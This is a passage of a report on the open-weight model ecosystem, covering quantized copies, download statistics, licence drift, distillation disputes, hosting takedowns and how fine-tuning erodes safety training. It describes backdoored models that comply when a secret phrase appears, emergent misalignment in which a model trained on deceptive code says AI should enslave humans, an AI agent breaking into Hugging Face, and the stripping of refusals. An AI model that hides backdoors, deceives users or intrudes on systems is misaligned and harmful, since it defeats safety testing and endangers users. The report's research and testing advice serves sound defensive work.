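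Running models at home became practical in March 2023, when Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. Gerganov wrote at the time that his goal was to run a model on a MacBook with four-bit quantization, and that the program "was hacked in an evening" (quoted in Willison 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). Willison had the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA working on his laptop that month. Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the team behind the main program for running models at home now belongs to the company that runs the main site for sharing them.

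According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, the number of Hugging Face pages that list GGUF, that program's file format, rose 464% in the first seven months of 2026. The number that list Transformers, the standard library for running and training models, rose 16% over the same period. The report recommends that businesses test quantized versions separately and that developers publish official, digitally signed ones at launch. A signature would prove who made a file but not that the smaller model behaves like the original, so businesses would still need to test it separately.

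Companies as well as hobbyists use quantized models. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff wanted to analyse the attack code, but leading closed models refused to help. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the staff instead ran a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

If DavidAU found a serious fault in Cold Fusion and deleted both pages, new users could no longer download it there, but existing copies would remain on other people's computers and work without an internet connection. Anyone with a copy could upload it again under another name.

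Businesses can also keep copies for years. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies may store a model's weights for their own use, and that a large organisation may download a model once and never return to the public page. DavidAU would have no list of these organisations and no way to update their copies.

A website can find exact duplicates by comparing file hashes. But quantizing a model or training it even slightly more changes the file and therefore its hash. Searching the tags for the parent's name finds only the copies whose publishers filled in the tags correctly. Comparing the weights could catch more copies, but only among files the website can access.

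Hosted models are easier to fix than downloaded ones. Perplexity could correct the version of R1 1776 that it served to customers, but not the copies that others had downloaded. Governments face the same limit. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* reports that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to China's best models. Restrictions could stop future releases from reaching other countries, but the Qwen models already there would keep working.

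It is hard to say how often copies outlive a deleted original. Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their figures leave out any that had already been deleted.

### What download counts measure

The study by Longpre and colleagues is the most detailed history of downloads from Hugging Face. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal records.

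The team counted at most one download per user per model per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. For most of the analysis, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its developers test their code.

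Annotators examined a smaller group of 2,875 models for details such as training methods. These were the 200 most downloaded models in each week of the study, and they accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The table shows the percentage of downloads for each type of publisher, and for quantized models from any publisher.

| Period | Companies | Individual users | Online communities | Universities and non-profits | Quantized models |
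|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 69.2 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 44.9 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |

Companies' share of downloads fell by almost half, while individuals' share more than doubled. Most of this change happened by 2023, and individuals' share dipped slightly in 2025. Longpre and colleagues link the early change to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, which thousands of people adapted to draw in particular styles. Two individuals best known for image tools, who publish as Bingsu and lllyasviel, account for 10% of all downloads over the whole period. Because the rise of individual developers began with image models, it is weaker evidence about small labs that post-train language models.

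The study's category of individual users also includes people who don't train models. Its published data lists the developer bartowski as a user, with 3.5 million downloads of a converted DeepSeek model. Unsloth does similar work but is listed as a company, and its GGUF copy of DeepSeek's R1 has 8.0 million downloads. The data lists lmstudio-community, an account that also converts models, as a community.

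Even after filtering, downloads are a weak measure of use. Automated tests that fetch a model every day for a month add 30 downloads, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, and states that they don't measure how often people run a model.

Raw download counts can be even more misleading. *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published by Hugging Face in August 2026, gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers for search. According to theCUBE Research's account of the report, the model was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. Much of the difference probably comes from automated systems repeatedly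 fetching the same file.

Excluding older models also has a drawback, since many businesses still use search models from 2021 or 2022. The later version of the paper therefore repeats the analysis with no age limit and with a limit of six months. Without the limit, old search and image-recognition models account for a visibly larger share of downloads. But the main pattern remains in both tests, with downloads becoming less concentrated in the early years and more concentrated again in 2025.

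### A few models get most of the downloads

Between January and August 2026, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of these had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of model pages accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Most fine-tunes therefore reach very few people.

Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models received 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a set of 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one week. Hugging Face probably confused the two groups, in which case downloads were less concentrated than it reported.

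The most downloaded models are much smaller than the ones that get the most publicity. Among models that state their size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for about 1%. In 2026, only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes, and none of the 25 most downloaded had come out that year.

This makes overall figures a poor guide to assistants like Hermes. Lambert and Brand partly avoid this problem by tracking about 1,500 major language models and excluding models that only support search or generate images. Among the tracked models, those with seven to nine billion parameters received 34% of downloads, more than any other size.

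### Tracing model families

Laufer and colleagues used the parent tags to build family trees for the 1.86 million models in their study. The tags also record whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. In the trees, an arrow connects each parent to its child. A merge can have several parents, and no model can be its own ancestor.

IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were fine-tunes, so all the later generations descended from those two fine-tunes.

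To see how traits pass from one generation to the next, the researchers compared the models' metadata, which includes tags for language, task, licence and software. They turned each model's metadata into a list of word frequencies, gave rare words more weight, and measured how closely pairs of lists matched. They used only fine-tunes in this analysis so that each model had a single parent.

Models in the same family were more alike than models chosen at random, and the resemblance weakened as the models became more distantly related. But two fine-tunes of the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. In biology, random mutations would usually produce the opposite result. Laufer and colleagues conclude that developers tend to make similar changes. For example, if two people fine-tune Qwen with Unsloth's software, both of their models may have an "unsloth"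 tag that the original doesn't have.

Descendant models also tend to list fewer languages, often just English. The researchers suggest that demand for English-language products may explain this. Descendants' licences change too, sometimes in ways that depart from the parent's terms.

However, a model's metadata may not match its behaviour. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen on English examples may tag the result as English only, even though it still answers in Chinese. The family trees can't show whether a fine-tune has kept its parent's political slant or its refusals. A modified model with no parent tag also appears to have no ancestors.

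### Counting Qwen's descendants

Alibaba's Qwen has more known derivatives than any other family, but the totals vary widely.

| Source | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, main count | March 2026 | more than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, every model that tags Qwen | March 2026 | more than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | more than 300,000 |

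Hugging Face's August figure for Qwen derivatives is about 38,000 higher than its main count in March, which is a plausible increase. According to Constellation Research, the August report gives a rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, or 27,000 to 31,500 over the 150 days between the two reports. The recorded increase may be larger because the March figure came from slightly older data.

Alibaba reports more downloads of its Qwen models than Hugging Face does. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites an emailed company statement claiming more than three billion downloads in six months, while TNW gives Hugging Face's count for the year as 2.045 billion. Downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site, may explain part of the difference. Qwen leads by either count, since Rai gives Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million.

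Google's models have the second-most derivatives, with 82,506, and Unsloth's have the third-most. Developers often start from Unsloth's copy of a model because it needs less memory, and their tags then list Unsloth as the parent. A ranking by parent can therefore place a converter such as Unsloth above companies that spent millions of dollars on pre-training.

### How much is post-training and how much is conversion

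Conversion is easier to measure than independent post-training, because a few large accounts do so much of it. Longpre and colleagues looked at models created between August 2024 and August 2025 and found that three repackaging groups received over 22% of the downloads. Adding up the shares they list for each group gives 24.4%:

- lmstudio-community, which converts models for the LM Studio program, had 16.4%.
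- comfy, which repackages image and video models for a program called ComfyUI, had 5.4%.
- mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, had 2.6%.

LM Studio's community account had more downloads of new models than DeepSeek's and Qwen's own pages combined, which had 14.2%. One reason is that the account publishes copies quickly. When Alibaba released its reasoning model QwQ-32B in March 2025, lmstudio-community created a page for its GGUF version 64 minutes after Alibaba created its own. By that October, the study's data showed 264,747 downloads for the community copy and 332,557 for Alibaba's.

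Alibaba now leaves most conversion of its Qwen models to others. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. If the August total of 151,448 derivatives includes all these conversions, they make up about 19% of it, and conversions to other formats would raise that share. The remaining derivatives include fine-tunes, adapters and merges by companies, students and hobbyists as well as independent labs.

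No study reports what share of downloads goes to independently post-trained models, but Longpre and colleagues' data suggests an upper limit. Among the most popular models, those that generate text received 20.3% of downloads in 2025. That share includes the large companies' own assistants and all the converted copies, so independently post-trained language models must have received much less. A few percent seems a reasonable guess, though small labs may do better among less popular models.

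The usual ways of assigning credit also hide these labs' work. Researchers can credit a download to the account that published the file, or follow the tags back to the original model and credit its maker. For a download of huginnfork's copy of Tess, they would credit either huginnfork or Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, but not migtissera, whose fine-tuning is the reason to choose Tess over Qwen.

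## Licences, provider terms and the rules of hosting sites

Several sets of private rules can apply to a modified model. The company that trained the starting model sets licence conditions. The company whose model generated the training examples may restrict how people use that model's output, and the site that hosts the modified model has its own content rules.

### What a base model's licence requires

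Nous Research had few licence conditions to meet when it made Arete-27B from Qwen3.8-27B. eWeek's news story on Qwen3.8-27B (2026) reports that the model has the Apache 2.0 licence, which developers also use for ordinary software. Anyone may use, change, sell or republish the model. A lab that republishes it must include a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files it changed, but it can set its own terms for its changes. The MIT licence is shorter and requires little more than keeping the notice.

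Neither licence limits what people do with a model. Alibaba couldn't invoke Apache 2.0 against Nous for changing Qwen's political answers, or against someone who trained Qwen to stop refusing requests.

Alibaba sets stricter terms for its largest model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants need a separate licence for it if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Few independent labs earn that much, but a hosting company that wants to sell a lab's fine-tune might.

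Nous built the two larger Hermes 4 models on Llama 3.1, which has stricter conditions. Under Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, anyone who publishes a derivative must pass on the agreement, include Meta's copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". They must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as fraud and weapons development. Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. The name of any published model made with Llama must begin with "Llama".

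Nous Research doesn't seem to have followed the naming rule. In its model card, *Hermes 4 — Llama-3.1 70B*, the model's name includes "Llama" but begins with "Hermes". The card lists Llama 3.1 as the base but tags the licence as "llama3". Mitchell (2024) compares the two licences line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The older licence required names to begin with "Llama 3", so the name doesn't fit that one either.

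Meta's licence requires the names of models built on Llama to begin with "Llama". Ai2 followed this rule with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B, but DeepSeek didn't with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta may have approved some of these names privately, or it may accept "Llama" anywhere in the name. The rule is useful to downloaders because a file usually keeps its name after it leaves Hugging Face but may lose the tag that identifies its parent model.

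The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's answers. If a lab used Llama 3.1 to write examples and trained Qwen on them, the name of the published model would have to begin with "Llama". The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) was stricter and banned using Llama's answers to improve any other large language model. Meta kept the naming rule for Llama 3.2 and in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

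### Licence drift

People who publish derivative models on Hugging Face choose the licence tag themselves. Laufer and colleagues compared the tags of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that they differed in 15% of the pairs, about 48,000.

Most licence changes were towards fewer restrictions. The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes. Google's Gemma terms came first and the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licences next, with Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences later. About 84% of the changes followed this order, compared with about half if the changes had been random.

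When models under Gemma terms changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma terms that Laufer and colleagues quote require publishers to give recipients a copy of the agreement. The terms also ban uses such as sexual chatbots. Someone who downloads a fine-tune with an Apache tag may never learn of either condition.

A changed tag doesn't always mean a broken licence. Hermes 4 70B would count as a change if its parent is tagged "llama3.1", but the difference looks like a simple mistake. A lab may also put stricter terms on its own changes to an Apache model. Replacing Gemma's terms with Apache 2.0 is much harder to justify without Google's permission.

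The developer of a Gemma fine-tune can license only the rights they have, which at most cover their own changes. The file is still largely Google's work, and tagging it "apache-2.0" does not waive Google's rights. A business that relies on the tag could therefore break Google's terms without knowing it.

Publishing an adapter by itself separates it more clearly from the original model. The developer can license the adapter's weights, and users get the original weights from Google under Google's terms. When two models are merged and one parent's licence bans commercial use, the merged model's licence should too, even if the other parent has an MIT licence.

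Copyright may not protect model weights, because it normally protects what people create, and training software calculates the weights. If it doesn't, a licence works mainly as a contract with whoever accepted it. Meta could then have a good claim against Nous but a weak one against someone who downloaded a copy from a third party and never accepted the licence.

No company seems to have enforced a model licence against a fine-tuner in a prominent court case. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. That is plausible, but companies can also settle disputes privately, and many developers may not have read the parent model's licence.

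Licences can still influence developers even when nobody sues. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms and require them to delete the model. A company with a public product would probably comply, because it is easy to find and has something to lose, but an anonymous developer has much less reason to.

Hosting sites also sometimes restrict models because of their licences. In June 2024 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it found the licence unclear. The developer, Stability AI, published looser terms the next month. Civitai could press for better terms because Stability AI needed hobbyists to adopt its model.

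### Terms on training with a model's answers

Developers of closed models don't release weights under a licence, so they restrict what customers do with the models' answers. According to KIberblick's German news report *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy bans training an AI model on Claude's answers without permission, and its commercial terms ban using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid using its models' answers to build competitors.

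These rules are contracts, so they mainly bind the account holder. *License to Distill*, on the website of the investment firm Variant, distinguishes people with valid accounts from those whom a provider has banned. The first group can include customers who sell records of their own conversations with Claude. A person who downloads those records and trains a model on them may never have had an Anthropic account. Vicuna's developers were in a similar position because they trained on ChatGPT conversations that other people had posted.

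Small labs have used both closed and open teachers.

| Model | Teacher | Rules on training with the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early Hermes models | GPT-4 | OpenAI bans using them to build competitors |
| Hermes 4 | DeepSeek's R1, among others | The MIT licence allows it, and DeepSeek says so explicitly |
| Arete-27B | Inkling | The Apache 2.0 licence has no ban |
| Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic bans it without permission |

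Nous gave the early Hermes models away, but that doesn't necessarily satisfy OpenAI's terms, since a free model can still compete with OpenAI's. The training data can also stay in use longer than the model. Teknium published the OpenHermes collection for anyone to reuse, and OpenAI can't remove it from models that other people have already trained on it.

Arete has the simplest position of the four. Willison (2026) confirms in *Inkling* that Arete's teacher model is under Apache 2.0, the same licence as the starting model, so Nous needed no special permission from Alibaba or Thinking Machines Lab.

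An open licence doesn't establish how the teacher model got its own abilities, though. Thinking Machines has acknowledged using distillation to develop Inkling, according to *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling to Challenge Chinese Open Source Dominance*. Arete's training data may therefore derive partly from the models Inkling learned from, even though Nous used only Inkling.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives an example of how hard distillation is to trace. A developer uses GPT to create training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs a huge number of documents through the small model and trains a new language model on the resulting text. It isn't obvious whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, or whether a ban on training competitors should cover it.

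Many individual developers openly train on a closed model's answers. In *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*, Jackrong describes fine-tuning Qwen with LoRA on two small datasets. One came from another Hugging Face user and, judging by its name, contains about 3,000 examples of Claude's reasoning. Jackrong paid for the project and published a beginner's guide to repeating it. The model was downloaded 564,287 times in a month, far more than most releases from small labs.

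Hosting service Featherless AI's page *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0. This licence suits Alibaba's weights and Jackrong's changes, but it can't waive Anthropic's terms for whoever collected Claude's answers. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.7-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*, malik-shafiq99 says the aim of a similar model is to bring "Claude-grade reasoning behavior" into a permissively licensed model. TeichAI, a two-member group, has published datasets named after GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with about a thousand examples.

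Providers have mostly tolerated labs training on their models' outputs. Interconnects writes that bans on building competing models have "largely gone unenforced". Its writer knows of only one prominent case, before the recent disputes with Chinese companies, in which a provider restricted corporate accounts. The article also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. The writer helped build Ai2's Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models, and so has a stake in the practice.

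### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In 2026 American companies began accusing Chinese ones of breaking these terms on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

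Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

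More accusations followed. Ofonagoro (2026) reports Anthropic's June claims against operators linked to Alibaba in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described people manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training, through ordinary interactions rather than by breaking into a database. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

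That month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They said that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory contains at least one error. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, so the general accusation could still be true. But the agencies published little of their evidence, and the companies making similar accusations compete with the ones they accuse.

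None of these documents contains an accusation against an independent lab. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies object mainly to fake accounts, resellers and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, all on a commercial scale. Jackrong published the Claude-trained model on 27 February, four days after Anthropic's first announcement, and was still updating the model's page in April. This doesn't mean that Anthropic approves of the model, but the company evidently had more serious problems to deal with.

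Small projects would be hard to catch simply because they send few requests. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, so five of them would have produced enough for a dataset of 3,000 examples. One busy programmer might send that many requests in normal work. To detect violations, Anthropic looks for thousands of similar prompts across coordinated accounts, so a hobbyist's requests may not stand out.

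The response to distillation could still affect small labs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If a provider wrongly suspected a small developer, that developer could train on worse answers without finding out.

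A business may also have to prove that it isn't distilling. KIberblick describes an anonymous complaint, posted on the forum Hacker News in November, that Anthropic had accused the writer's company of training on Claude's answers and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said the company trains no models and suspected that its automated tests had triggered the accusation. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message, so nobody can confirm the story. If it is true, even companies that follow the rules could lose access suddenly.

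Congress is considering a bill that would make some breaches of these terms grounds for sanctions. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) targets foreign adversaries that copy closed American models. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of model extraction depends heavily on companies' terms of service, which companies can change whenever they like and which often ban things that pose little security risk. She would instead target systematic copying through fraudulent accounts, and explicitly protect open-source development and academic research.

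Her version would distinguish Jackrong from MiniMax much more clearly. A company that uses thousands of false accounts has deceived its supplier, whatever it does with the answers, but someone who trains a free model on 3,000 published examples may at most have helped someone else break a contract. It would be odd to treat both as theft just because the same sentence in a provider's terms covers them.

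Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson for a law that would let companies train on any data they collect but stop them from banning distillation. Its appeal is consistency, since the leading companies themselves trained on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic's main counterargument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that releasing their weights spreads dangerous abilities further. That concern would also apply to a sufficiently capable model made by a hobbyist who had broken no contract.

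Losing their starting models would probably hurt independent labs more than losing their teacher models. Interconnects warns that lawmakers could make it legally risky to use Chinese models trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, and argues that this would mostly hurt Western academics and small companies, who would have no immediate replacement. Inkling and Ergo have since given them stronger American options, but Nous Research still considered Qwen3.8-27B the most capable model for local use when it chose a base for Arete.

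### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face's content rules apply to a model whatever its licence. Anyone can report a page, and the company can ask the publisher to change it, restrict access or take it down. Publishers can label a model as not suitable for all audiences.

A publisher can "gate" a model, requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or review each one. Meta gates its Llama models, but its licence lets people republish them, and Nous has posted several on pages without a gate. Meta can therefore record who downloads its own copies but can't control who gets the models.

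The best-known removal was of GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who later helped lead Open Assistant, made the model by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. He had bots use it to post on the board without telling other users, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Many researchers objected. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

People who already had GPT-4chan shared it by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. The instructions for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, later included links to these copies. Hugging Face's decision ended the company's own distribution of the model and made it harder to find by accident, but couldn't stop anyone determined to get a copy.

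Payment companies can pressure sites that depend on paying users. In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content, partly to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor dropped it in May anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI images. That month, Civitai also banned models that imitate real people, shortly after the US passed a law against publishing sexual images without consent. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

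These were image models, mostly small adapters that are quick to copy. But a language model's adapter can also be small, and a 17-gigabyte quantized model isn't difficult to move. Pressure on one site may send models to another unless both have similar rules. Payment companies also have less influence over a developer who, like Jackrong, gives models away and pays for everything personally.

Copyright notices can work faster because American law protects websites that promptly remove the reported material. After Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, it had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*. Meta had also sent copyright notices to GitHub after the original LLaMA leaked, but the weights kept spreading elsewhere.

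Anthropic would have a weaker case against a model trained on Claude's answers. The model contains none of Claude's code or weights, and Anthropic's commercial terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Anthropic could still complain to Hugging Face or close the account used to collect the data. By the time Jackrong's model had half a million monthly downloads, though, others had published 36 fine-tunes, 16 adapters and 38 quantized versions of it.

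## What modification does to safety training

A developer who trains a model to write better marketing copy may accidentally make it more willing to explain how to defraud pensioners. Nous Research deliberately made Hermes less likely to refuse and published its RefusalBench scores, so people who download the model know roughly what to expect. Other people remove a model's refusals because they want help with fraud or hacking. Testing can catch accidental changes and a good model card can explain deliberate ones, but neither stops someone who wants a harmful model.

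All of these changes are possible because further training can weaken or remove refusals, often cheaply and without harming the model's other abilities.

### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the first well-known evidence that fine-tuning can accidentally undo safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B assistant and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary public datasets, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

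| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | not tested | 0 | 18.8 |

None of these datasets was meant to make a model harmful, but nearly all their examples show an assistant doing what someone asked. The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the new examples, so it doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forgot their earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it.

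In both models, refusals declined more for requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning than for requests in most other categories. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the loss, so a hobbyist who chooses these settings to save time may do more damage to a model's refusals.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced harmful responses, but not to the original model's level. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Mixing 250 refusal examples into Alpaca lowered the rate to 21.8%. Using 1,000 gave 22.1%, which is effectively the same, since a rate near 20% on 330 questions has a standard error of about two points.

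Deliberate attacks were far more effective, with a small set of harmful examples raising the rate to at least 80% in both models. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could still inspect the training data or close the customer's account.

Both models are now very old, and these percentages don't predict how much a fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B would lose. A lab that starts from a base model in the strict sense, as Nous did for Hermes 4 14B, has few trained refusals to lose and must add its own.

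### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

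On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, so the 20% figure shows how strong the effect can be rather than how often an ordinary user would see it.

Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the deception the examples implied, not just from the faulty code.

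Training a model on insecure code can make it hostile or deceptive without removing its refusals. A model trained this way still refused many harmful requests, more than a model trained to comply with everything. A lab that tested only refusals could miss the change.

Later work made the finding more relevant to small labs. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect in Qwen models with as few as half a billion parameters by training adapters on datasets such as bad medical advice. Some of the models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that the damage was often easy to repair, and that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour.

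A version of the original study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They recorded activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads a prompt. Activations from before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer each question afterwards, so the differences between questions come partly from the starting model.

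Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They didn't find a strong example, which suggests that a lab can't rely on adjusting its training settings to make up for bad data.

In the experiments that produced the effect, almost every answer was insecure or harmful, which is far worse than most datasets. DataForge's judges may let some wrong answers into the Hermes data, but occasional mistakes among millions of good examples are much less likely to produce the same effect.

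### What to test before release

A small lab should first run the same harmful requests, with identical settings, on its model and on the model it started from. The comparison shows what the lab's training changed, whereas an absolute score would also include faults the original model already had. The lab should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, because fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much.

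If two models each write 1,000 tokens in reply to each of 330 requests, the 660,000 tokens cost $1.32 at an assumed $2 per million. Using another model to judge the answers might add a few dollars. A set this size would easily reveal a change like the ones Qi and colleagues found, but it can't establish that a model is safe. Even if all 330 answers were acceptable, the true failure rate on similar requests could still be nearly 1%.

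Tests should cover each version that people will use. Perplexity's R1 1776 started refusing again when quantized to eight bits, and Hermes 4 14B was much more willing to answer with reasoning turned on. A multilingual model also needs tests in more than one language. Merged models need their own tests, even if the developer has tested both parents. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that common merging methods can pass on one parent's unsafe behaviour along with its skills.

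Capability benchmarks can't replace tests of refusals. In November 2026 someone broke into a service run by Prime Intellect, the maker of INTELLECT-3, and replaced its hosted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a publicly available copy that had lost its refusals. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Prime Intellect later tested the substitute on two capability benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, its scores hadn't changed. A short, regular test of refusals would have exposed the swap.

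The lab should also ask the model open-ended questions on subjects outside the training data, to look for emergent misalignment. If the training covered chemistry, biology or computer security, the lab should check whether the model has become more capable of dangerous tasks as well as more willing to attempt them. Most small labs lack the experts to do this properly, but they can at least describe the training data and say which tests they didn't run.

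None of these tests protects against a dishonest publisher. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a request contained a secret phrase. The share of its answers that got the most harmful score was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it. Someone who downloaded a model like this and tested it carefully would probably conclude that it was safe.

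### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models refused readily, as Nous's RefusalBench results for gpt-oss-20b showed. But before releasing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would train the refusals away, and tested how dangerous the larger model could then become.

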